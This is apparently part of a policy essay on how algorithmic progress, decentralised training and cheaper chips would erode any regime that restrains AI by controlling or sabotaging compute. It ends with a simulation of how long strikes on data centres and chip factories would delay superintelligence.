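Ho's review gives a best guess that the computing needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, but it also raises a reason to doubt that rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so the rate implies that the later model's methods are about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs do not look that different.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data could explain much of the gap. Meta's Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3 learned from huge quantities of computer-generated maths, code and multiple-choice questions, which are the sort of material benchmarks contain. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. On this account, part of the measured efficiency comes from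 training models for the tests people choose.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tried to separate the effects of model and data improvements. They compared GPT-2's recipe with that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, and a 2019 collection of pages linked from Reddit with a much larger and more carefully filtered collection from 2025. On a simple reading of their results, data accounts for most of the progress between 2019 and 2024, though they call that reading naive. Gundlach urges caution in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), partly because OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-2 many times over on the same text, which wastes compute. A developer who used a bigger collection once would have saved a lot of compute even if the text were no better. Gundlach guesses that better text quality alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of two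 to four.

If data explains much of the progress, sabotaging data centres targets the wrong thing. A data set fits on ordinary disks, so copies stored elsewhere would survive an attack on a cluster. People also make a good deal of the data by hand, and Ho notes that Surge AI, which sells such work, had revenue of over $1 billion. But the best data belongs to a few companies. An outsider can download the filtered web pages but would have to buy, steal or recreate the rest, and recreating it with AI takes compute.

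### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

Another explanation for the fast estimates is more encouraging for anyone who wants to restrain AI by controlling compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 implied by the 2024 paper from the gains of individual techniques. They trained small models, changed one technique at a time, and measured how much more compute the older technique needed to reach the same performance. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. The gains also overlapped, so the techniques together gave a 7.9-fold gain rather than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects. Including published figures for techniques they did not test still left the total below 100-fold.

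They found most of the missing gain in two changes that matter more as training runs grow. The first is the switch from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) to transformers. An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, can relate each piece directly to every earlier one. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical size of a notable training run in 2023, implies a 352-fold advantage.

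The second change is the Chinchilla rebalancing. A developer with a bigger budget can train a bigger model, use more data, or do both. Influential advice from 2020 favoured bigger models. In 2022 the researchers behind Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Correcting the balance made little difference in small runs, but it cut the computing needed 3.7-fold at 2023 sizes. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, the two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

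Steven Byrnes explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) how one old invention can therefore look like steady yearly progress. If the industry had adopted transformers in 2018, discovered nothing afterwards, and kept training bigger ones, their advantage over LSTMs of the same size would have kept widening, and the standard method would have counted this as better algorithms every year. Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with a series of ever larger transformers that all use one further improvement. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't improve after the initial doubling when measured against plain transformers.

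However, the experiments were tiny. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so the results for modern sizes depend on extending the trend by several powers of ten. The calculation is also sensitive to how well LSTMs scale, which few people have studied. It leaves out everything after 2023, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and has produced much of the recent improvement. Ho finds the argument plausible but notes that models improved a good deal in the year before the review without much growth in training compute. Better data might explain that improvement.

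The NanoGPT speedrun provides independent evidence that progress is slow when model size stays fixed. In this public contest, programmers try to train a small model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Since the model never grows, the contest excludes gains from scale. Gundlach calculates that efficiency at this size improved about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, or perhaps 2.2-fold with better data included. Byrnes's estimate is even lower. He thinks improvements to the core algorithms since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He says he has no experience of training language models, and his estimate excludes data and several other sources of improvement, so it is best taken as a lower bound.

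Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper to work out what this means for small developers. A developer whose training runs grew with the frontier would have gained about 21,400-fold in efficiency from new algorithms, almost 140 times the 155-fold gain of one whose runs stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought concludes that efficiency doubled about every 13 months at the smaller size and every 7 months at the frontier, but it spreads the gains over 2017 to 2025. Gundlach spreads the 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023, which makes the doubling time at the smaller size about 18 months.

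If small clusters do gain that much less, a threat that keeps clusters small also prevents much of the algorithmic progress that would otherwise undermine it. Forethought similarly concludes that legal limits on training runs would stay effective for longer and depend less on restricting research. The finding also weakens a calculation in the first section, in which a cluster that had lost eight-ninths of its chips caught up after two years. That calculation multiplied compute by efficiency, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that this is valid only if a new method helps equally at every scale. If new methods help small clusters less, the damaged cluster would probably take longer than two years to catch up.

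Whether newer techniques behave the same way is less certain. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably does, because small models rarely succeed at hard tasks, so there is little to reward in training. But it knows of no conclusive experiment.

### Whether algorithms improve without more compute

Researchers disagree about whether algorithms could keep improving if the supply of compute stopped growing. The clearest model in which they could not keep up their pace is that of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by the time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. It is the length of software task, in hours of human work, that an AI system completes half the time. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and efficiency improves only because researchers run experiments:

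growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*^λ / *A*^β

Here *A* is efficiency, *E* is the compute spent on experiments, *c* is a constant, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as more are found. *A* can keep growing at a steady rate only if *E* grows fast enough to offset this increasing difficulty. In the long run, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If compute grows half as fast, efficiency and the time horizon also grow half as fast.

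In the model, algorithms would still improve if compute stopped growing altogether, but more and more slowly. Suppose efficiency is tripling each year when compute stops growing, and β is 1, so that every doubling of efficiency makes the next percentage gain twice as hard. After five years, efficiency would have risen about 6.5-fold, compared with 243-fold on the old trend.

Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. The model then projects that AI able to do a month-long task half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. They also show that within two families of models, time horizon rises with training compute in the way they assumed. This supports the link between compute and capability, but it doesn't test whether research depends on compute alone. The projected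 delay depends mostly on that assumption, which they acknowledge rules out a software-only acceleration.

Such an acceleration could happen if AI systems did the research themselves. A better algorithm would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, which would then find the next improvement sooner. According to Ho's review, each round of improvement comes faster than the last if doubling the total research effort so far more than doubles efficiency, but the process fizzles out if it less than doubles efficiency. Existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

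Those estimates assumed that efficiency triples each year. If it instead rises tenfold, as Ho suggests, the return on research looks several times higher and a runaway looks more likely. But if much of the past gain came from enlarging training runs, the estimates attribute to research some progress that was due to chips, and a runaway looks less likely. Ho leans towards the sceptical view, but still gives roughly a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement within a year of automating AI research.

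Researchers have also studied other possible limits on AI progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow such an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even after millions of AI researchers had replaced humans, they would still have to divide up their work and recombine it, which could slow them down.

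Scale-dependence might even help an acceleration. In Forethought's account, larger training runs make new methods available that were useless or invisible at smaller sizes. If an acceleration began with far more compute than today's, many of these methods could still be unused. This is a problem for MAIM, which allows clusters to keep growing as long as nobody starts an intelligence recursion. After ten years of successful deterrence, the eventual recursion could start with much more hardware and more left to discover.

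The historical evidence suggests that compute is a bottleneck, since algorithms have never improved quickly at the frontier while compute stood still. But all of that evidence comes from a time when machines did not do most of the research.

### AI systems that do AI research

That second gap in the evidence is starting to close. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports quick progress on CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing results is a long way from original research, which Anthropic acknowledges by calling it a prerequisite. Models can also work for longer. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tasks can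 measure.

AI systems' judgement about what to try next is harder to measure, but it has also improved. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice of next step was as good as the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.

Researchers disagree about how much coding agents speed up research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, infers from this that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company's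 compute supply had also risen substantially, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the agents. Of the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half still needed at least one human intervention.

AI systems that do research run on the chips that sabotage would destroy. If a laboratory that had automated most of its research lost its data centre, it would lose much of its workforce as well as its experiments, while a human team would still have its people. Automation would speed up a large developer's progress but could leave it more exposed to an attack. A hidden project with few chips would benefit less from automation, unless it could rent AI researchers from a company that runs them openly.

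### How long a barrier lasts

These rates can be turned into a rough lifetime for any policy that relies on keeping large amounts of compute out of the wrong hands. Suppose that a dangerous capability needs *T* FLOP with today's methods, and that actors whom nobody controls can muster *U*. Each year, better methods divide the requirement by *a*, and better hardware multiplies what the same money buys by *h*. The gap *T*/*U* therefore shrinks by a factor of *a* × *h* a year, and it closes after

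years = ln(*T*/*U*) / ln(*a* × *h*)

A run the size of Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is 10,000 times larger than one of 5 × 10²² FLOP. About fifteen Nvidia H100s could do the smaller run in a hundred days if each managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. With *T*/*U* at 10,000, the barrier lasts as follows.

| Efficiency growth a year (*a*) | Basis for the figure | Hardware growth a year (*h*) | Years |
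|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | MIRI's estimate for catching up | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 3 | The 2024 paper | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| 1.6 | Gundlach's figure for small models | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| 1.2 | Assumed, with research restricted and hardware frozen | 1 | 50 |

The hardware figure of 1.5 is the only well-measured input, and it matches the improvement in compute per dollar that Genewein and colleagues report for the past six decades. The gap of 10,000 is an assumption, because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need or how much a determined group could assemble in secret. The formula holds the group's budget fixed, and a growing budget would reduce every figure in the table.

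An error in the gap matters less than an error in *a*. If the true gap is 100,000, the barrier lasts only a year and a half longer at *a* = 3, whereas an error in *a* can change the answer by a decade. This favours measures that slow the growth of efficiency and hardware over measures that only widen the initial gap. Threats against data centres mostly widen the gap, and they slow efficiency only to the extent that research also needs the big clusters. If research followed the model of Whitfill and colleagues, with experimental compute frozen and β equal to 1, a barrier that would otherwise last 6.1 years would last nearly 16.

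*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a scenario in which a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Governing AI through compute would then probably become infeasible.

Because the gains depend on scale, *a* in the formula varies with the size of the training run. A regime that stopped training runs from growing would remove the part of the measured gain that came from their growth, so the figure for small models may be a better guide than the well-known threefold figure. A hidden project also already has the two largest past gains, transformers and the knowledge of how to balance model size against data, so neither can close the gap again.

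But a new invention of the same kind could close most of the gap at once. A developer pursuing a very advanced capability gets the benefit the invention brings at that level, even with a small cluster. A 352-fold improvement at that level, which is what the transformer gave over the LSTM at 2023 sizes, would cut a 10,000-fold gap to 28-fold. At *a* = 3, closing the rest would take a little over two years. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute would make such inventions harder to find, since their advantage may look modest in small experiments. That was true of the Chinchilla rebalancing, but the transformer beat the LSTM almost eightfold in the group's own experiments, on models small enough to train on a single chip.

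## Training across many sites and running models on cheap hardware

Dividing a training run among several sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange so much data. Since 2023, researchers have cut that traffic by factors of hundreds or thousands, and both large companies and loose groups of volunteers have trained models across distant sites.

### Why distance used to matter

In ordinary training, chips process the examples in batches. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes its share of the batch and calculates how every parameter should change. The groups then average their results to keep the copies identical and start on the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips update each other several times a second. One slow or broken chip can hold up the rest.

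Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows why home internet connections are too slow to exchange full model updates at every training step. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, one exchange at 32 bits per parameter and an upload speed of 60 megabits a second would take about eight days. The training run needed some 235,000 exchanges, so it would have taken about 5,000 years.

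DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication") is a method from 2023 that makes exchanges between sites much rarer. Every site starts with the same model and trains it alone for a number of steps, using its own share of the data. It then sends the others only the net change in each parameter. The sites merge these changes into one model and continue from there. In the original experiments, sites could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in performance, which cuts the traffic 500-fold.

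Later methods also shrink each message. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a model with 72 billion parameters that about twenty participants trained over ordinary internet connections. If each participant had sent every change at 32 bits after every step, it would have uploaded 288 gigabytes a time, or 8,640 gigabytes over thirty steps. Instead, each one trained alone for thirty steps and then sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. A change took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position:

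ordinary message: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

compressed message: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

Compression made each message 146 times smaller, and participants sent one message for every thirty that ordinary training would have needed. Together, these reductions cut traffic about 4,400-fold, from 8,640 gigabytes to about 2. Participants kept a record of the changes they had left out and added them to later messages, so small changes could still build up and have an effect.

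The saving makes training less efficient, because models trained separately drift apart, and merging them does not give quite the same result as training together. Epoch AI cites experiments in which using eight sites instead of one did as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, they would need about six times as much compute as a central cluster to train an equally good model. This is a long extrapolation from eight sites, but it suggests that the extra compute needed grows much more slowly than the number of sites.

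*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods. A large company can spread a training run over its own data centres, or a community can train a model over the internet without central control. A company's run would still have sites to attack, though more of them, whereas a run spread across thousands of small owners may have no site worth attacking.

### One company with many large sites

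Google has built data centres close enough together to share work. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes three Google sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha that are about 15 miles apart, and a fourth about 50 miles away. Google divided the training of its Gemini 2.5 model among several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a much larger hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, on 23 sites across the eastern United States. Each site would draw between 300 and 800 megawatts, and 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre would join them. The sites would exchange their results after every batch, without DiLoCo. A batch would take about 4.8 seconds to process and the exchange less than a quarter of a second, so the run would take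 at most about 5% longer than on a single campus. The network would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

The calculation may be too optimistic for a run that large. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* had put the limit for an efficient three-month run at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with present technology, because chips in a larger run would spend too much time moving data. That limit is still forty times Grok 4's compute, so it is no obstacle to spreading a run of today's size over several sites.

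Google DeepMind has since shown that the sites may not need special cables. Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can supply. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Models trained with it averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training.

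*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system whose most relevant feature for sabotage is how it handles the loss of hardware. The system divides chips into groups called learners, which never wait for each other. A central program collects changes from whichever learners report in, even if only one does, and merges them. The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so a chip broke about every half minute. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its capacity on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can drop broken chips and carry on. When the researchers removed whole learners, the others continued training, and the missing ones rejoined when they came back.

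These tests simulated accidents, which happen at random and are usually brief, whereas an attacker would choose the most valuable sites and destroy them permanently. The run would then continue more slowly, with fewer chips. The same system can also mix chips of different ages and speeds in one run, so the victim of an attack could use whatever older hardware survived.

Suppose a developer had Epoch AI's ten gigawatts on 23 sites. An attacker who destroyed the largest, which draws 800 megawatts, would remove 8% of the developer's compute. If efficiency triples every year, as in the earlier examples, the developer would recover that loss in about a month. The attacker would have to destroy about twenty sites to cause the two-year delay that followed from losing eight-ninths of a single cluster. All of the sites would be large enough for satellites to find, but twenty strikes across a rival's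 territory would look much more like the start of a war than one strike would, which makes the threat harder to believe.

Companies have so far preferred to put as much as they can on one campus, because using several sites requires extra permits and network links, and because they worry that some future training method might need more communication than distant sites can manage. But utilities are reluctant to promise several gigawatts to one customer in one place, and requests for grid connections above 200 megawatts have taken more than 55 months. Epoch AI expects companies to keep building single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and to link several sites once they want more than ten gigawatts. Frontier developers may therefore spread their training across sites for reasons unrelated to sabotage.

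### Thousands of small owners

Training over the open internet began on a small scale. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, using up to 14 machines with eight H100s each. The machines trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about eight minutes combining their results, so the chips were computing for 82% of the time. Nobody trained the same model on a central cluster for comparison, but Epoch AI thinks the loss in quality from distributed training was modest, because INTELLECT-1 did about as well as a small Qwen model trained with a similar amount of compute.

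Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by improving an existing model with reinforcement learning. More than 800 machines produced attempts at problems, and a smaller group used the results to update the model. This kind of training is easier to spread across sites than pretraining, because machines can make their attempts separately, even with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training, the distance between machines should matter less. However, Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a central cluster.

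Covenant-72B is the largest of the finished training runs over the internet. Each participant supplied at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which were computing about 94.5% of the time. At least seventy participants came and went during training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Llama 2, released in 2023, did better on several other tests and was trained on nearly twice as much text. But Covenant-72B's training data was newer and better filtered, which could hide some of the performance lost to distributed training. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a standard model that people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024.

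In DiLoCo and similar methods, each participant normally holds the whole model, so few people own enough hardware to join. According to Cruz in *Orion-100B*, renting a Covenant participant's eight chips costs about $50 an hour. His company, Macrocosmos, splits the model itself, so that each machine holds only some of the layers and passes its results to the next. It began training a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 separate A100s, an older Nvidia chip that rents for $1.25 an hour, in five American data centres. Training ran about 65% as fast as it would have on chips in one place. But Macrocosmos stopped after two days to save money, so the run shows that the system works but gives little evidence of how good the finished model would have been. Pluralis came closer to pooling hardware from many small owners when it trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips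 around the world.

The compute figures below are based on the rule that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Consilience is a model that the company Nous Research trained over the internet. Google's entry is the experiment that used the most compute in the paper by Douillard, Rush and colleagues.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
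|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
| Google's experiment (2026) | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10²² | 17,000 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,100 |
| Orion-100B (2026, unfinished) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 |

More compute does not guarantee a better model. Consilience used almost five times as much as INTELLECT-1, but the version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what random guessing among four answers would give.

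Decentralised training runs have been closing the gap to the frontier, but the latest ones may not be. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while that of frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came out some fifteen months later. That is roughly fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier, though two runs are weak evidence of a trend. Grok 4 dates from 2025, so if the frontier has kept growing at the same rate, the gap is now larger than the table suggests.

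Training over the internet is limited more by a shortage of chips than by a lack of methods. Epoch AI thinks existing techniques could together support it at frontier scale, though nobody has tested the combination at that size. To estimate how many chips volunteers might contribute, it looked at Folding@home, in which members of the public lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak rate, Folding@home could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days, a twenty-fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The hardware behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a one-gigawatt AI site that could do 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that internet projects were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade but might not be far behind it.

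A threat of sabotage has little force against such a network, because destroying one of the 1,700 chips in the Pluralis run would have removed less than a thousandth of its hardware. But governments would have other ways to intervene. A run that recruits strangers takes place in public, and Covenant's participants coordinated through a public blockchain and exchanged their results through storage owned by one American company, Cloudflare. A court order to Cloudflare might have disrupted the run more than an attack on any participant.

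The hardest case for deterrence between states is a government directing a training run across hundreds of medium-sized data centres in its own territory. It would have the budget and authority that volunteers lack, without a company's reliance on giant sites, so losing any one site would matter little. INTELLECT-1 and its successors are too small to show how well this would work at the frontier, but Google's bandwidth figures suggest that the links between sites would not be the main difficulty.

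### Cheaper chips

If the compute that a dollar buys keeps growing 1.5-fold a year, the same money will buy about 58 times as much after ten years. This is slow compared with progress in algorithms. Without better algorithms, cheaper chips would take about 23 years to close the 10,000-fold gap in the previous section's example. Cheaper chips do not help a poor developer keep up with a rich one, because the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues report. They are a much greater threat to a regime meant to keep a fixed capability out of reach than to one meant only to slow the leaders.

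The cost of using a finished model falls faster, because better software and cheaper chips both reduce it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends continue. A task that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Researchers have measured the software gains for only a few years, so the ten-year figure is a rough guide at best.

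Capable models already reach consumer hardware quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single high-end gaming card, which cost under $2,500, could run open-weight models that matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. The comparison relied on benchmarks, which may overstate how capable small models are, so the lag in practical usefulness is probably longer. The finding also applies only to running models that somebody else has trained, because a single gaming card could not train them.

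### Why a finished model needs so few chips

Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Producing one token takes only about two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer, around 750 words, takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. A chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 38 years to train the model and less than half a second to do the arithmetic for the answer. In practice the answer would take longer, because the chip must also repeatedly fetch the parameters from memory.

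Memory therefore determines how many chips are needed to run a model. At 16 bits each, 72 billion parameters take up 144 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s with 80 gigabytes apiece. Larger models need more chips, but not many more. Barnett, in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run, and that the parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte. Nvidia (2026) described running what it calls frontier-class models on eight of its DGX Spark machines, small desktop computers with 128 gigabytes of memory each, or about a terabyte in total.

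An attack on a training site cannot eliminate a model that the developer has finished and copied. Training produces many copies, because the developer spreads the model over many chips and saves versions along the way. Barnett describes proving that every copy is gone as an unsolved problem, so even a developer that had deleted its model could not prove this to a rival government. The threat of sabotage is therefore much stronger before a dangerous model exists than afterwards.

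Copies also limit how much an attack in the middle of a run can delay a model. Suppose a run needs a hundred days, and an attacker destroys eight-ninths of the chips on day eighty. If the developer has a saved version elsewhere, only twenty days' work is left. That would take 180 days on the remaining ninth of the chips, so the attack would delay the model by about five months. If the same attack came on the first day, the run would take 900 days.

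Destroying chips would still limit a developer that already had a dangerous model, because the number of chips determines how many copies it can run at once. If each copy needs eight chips, a cluster of 100,000 chips can run 12,500 copies, while 800 chips left in a few racks can run 100. That loss would matter a great deal if the model were dangerous because it could do the work of thousands of researchers, but much less if one copy could design a weapon. Some models also get their best results by reasoning at length or trying a problem many times, so a developer with only a few chips might not get the model's full performance quickly enough for it to be useful.

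### How concentrated chips and chip-making remain

All of these routes need chips, and most AI chips are still in places that a government could find. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, though that must still mean at least dozens. Epoch AI estimated that New Carlisle, the largest site at the end of 2025, had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which was less than 2% of the world's stock. More than fifty sites of that size would be needed to hold the whole stock.

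If rival states could watch and strike 99% of the world's AI chips, the other 1% could still repeat the largest training run of mid-2025, provided that somebody could combine them in one project. One per cent of the stock of 16 million H100-equivalents is 160,000. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, they would perform about 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days, slightly more than Grok 4's training run. With the sixfold penalty that Epoch AI extrapolates for 10,000 participants, the project would need between 5% and 6% of the stock. Covenant-72B used about 160 chips at a time, though of a faster type, and it would take a large company or a state to assemble a thousand times as many.

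AI chips are made in fewer places than they are used. A small number of factories produce nearly all the advanced ones, and these factories depend on a few suppliers of high-bandwidth memory and of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips as they leave the factories than to find those already sold, and points out that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

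Spreading training across many sites does not ease this constraint, because a developer that loses chips at any site has to wait for replacements from the same few factories. The factories are an awkward target for a threat, though, because many states that might want to attack them also depend on them for chips.

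## A simulation of strikes on AI computing

In 2026, a researcher whom Delaney mentored built a simulation of the United States and China to estimate how many years a government would gain by attacking its rival's data centres. The researcher concluded that destroying compute alone would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years, but would not stop a determined state from eventually building it.

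The simulation starts from a target, the effective compute a project needs to train a dangerous model. It uses two targets from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One corresponds to AI that does AI research better than the best humans, and the other to superintelligence.

The second step is to forecast how much compute each country will have. The forecast takes the growth of the world total from Romeo Dean's projection and uses Epoch AI's records of clusters and frontier developers to divide that total between and within countries. China's share of the world's AI compute starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the date of the attack, because the simulation assumes that the United States will have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and the renting of chips abroad.

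The third step uses the AI Futures Project's model of software progress to estimate how much a project's algorithms improve with the compute it has. In that model, research needs chips too, so an attack reduces the training a project can do and slows its discovery of better methods.

Finally, the author removes some of the compute, recalculates when the project reaches its target, and counts the difference as the delay. The runs vary in how much compute the attack destroys, whether it also hits the chip supply, whether it continues, and whether the victim gives its surviving chips to one project. The code is public, and an interactive version lets people try their own assumptions.

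### Existing chips and future chips

The mildest attack in the simulation destroys 50% to 90% of a country's installed compute. This changes the date of superintelligence very little, because each year's construction adds more compute than the year before.

Some simple arithmetic shows how fast construction can make up the loss. Suppose a country's installed compute doubles every six months, which is about how fast the compute in the largest training runs has grown. An attack destroys 90% of it, and construction continues on schedule. Count the compute installed on the day of the attack as 1. Six months later the country had planned to have 2. It has the 0.1 that survived plus the 1 it has built since, or 1.1 in all. The number of months by which it trails its own plan is

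months behind = 6 × log₂(planned compute / actual compute)

This gives about 20 months on the day of the attack, 5 after half a year, 2 after a year and 1 after eighteen months. The table compares that attack with three others that also affect future chips.

| Months after the attack | Planned compute | Months behind: 90% of installed chips destroyed | Months behind: 90% of new chips never made | Months behind: both | Months behind: both, plus destruction of 90% of the chips still made |
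|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 18 | 8 | 1 | 13 | 20 | 33 |
| 24 | 16 | less than 1 | 16 | 20 | 36 |

These are delays in hardware alone, so they are not forecasts of when a country would reach superintelligence. But they follow the same pattern as the simulation's results.

An attack on the chip supply has no effect on the first day, but its effect grows each month. In the simulation, the greatest delay it causes is nearly ten times that caused by an attack on existing data centres. The author thinks that destroying the leading factories would probably remove more than 90% of future compute for years, even if the companies that supply the factories were unharmed. A factory typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

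Combining the two attacks adds little to the maximum delay, but it lets the attacker wait longer before striking and still cause a long delay. In the table, the attack on supply alone would eventually leave the country 20 months behind, and destroying the installed chips as well causes that delay immediately.

In the most extreme attack, the strikes continue indefinitely. After the first strikes, the attacker destroys 90% of the new compute that comes online every month, and little comes online because the chip factories are also gone. This causes by far the longest delay in the simulation, partly because each further loss adds more delay when little compute remains. The attacker also has to bomb a nuclear-armed country for years, which makes a later settlement much harder to reach.

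These delays depend a good deal on how fast installed compute grows. If it took a year to double instead of six months, the country that lost 90% of its chips would still be about ten months behind after a year and four months behind after two. Under the most extreme attack, its lag would approach six and a half years instead of a little over three.

### Why early attacks work best

If compute doubles every six months, 98% of the chips that will exist in three years have not been made yet, compared with 29% of those that will exist in three months. Destroying the chip factories would therefore deprive a project that finishes in three years of nearly all its compute, but one that finishes in three months of less than a third.

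However, a government is unlikely to attack when an attack would be most effective. Three years before superintelligence, there may be little sign that it is coming. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive, so a leader would have to start a war based on one group's forecast. In the simulation, attacks on supply stop adding much delay at about the time when it becomes clear how powerful the models are, because most of the chips the project needs are already in its data centres. The attacker then has to strike the data centres directly.

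The author gave figures for this decline in a comment under *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*. If the leading developer loses 90% of its present and future compute and the chip supply is also attacked, superintelligence arrives about seven and a half years late. The delay shrinks towards six months as the attack gets closer to the date when the developer would have finished training.

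In the AI Futures Model, the length of the delay similarly depends on timing when compute merely stops growing. With one forecaster's inputs, stopping growth at the start of 2027 delays the automation of coding from 2030 to 2039, while stopping it at the start of 2029 causes a delay of about a year.

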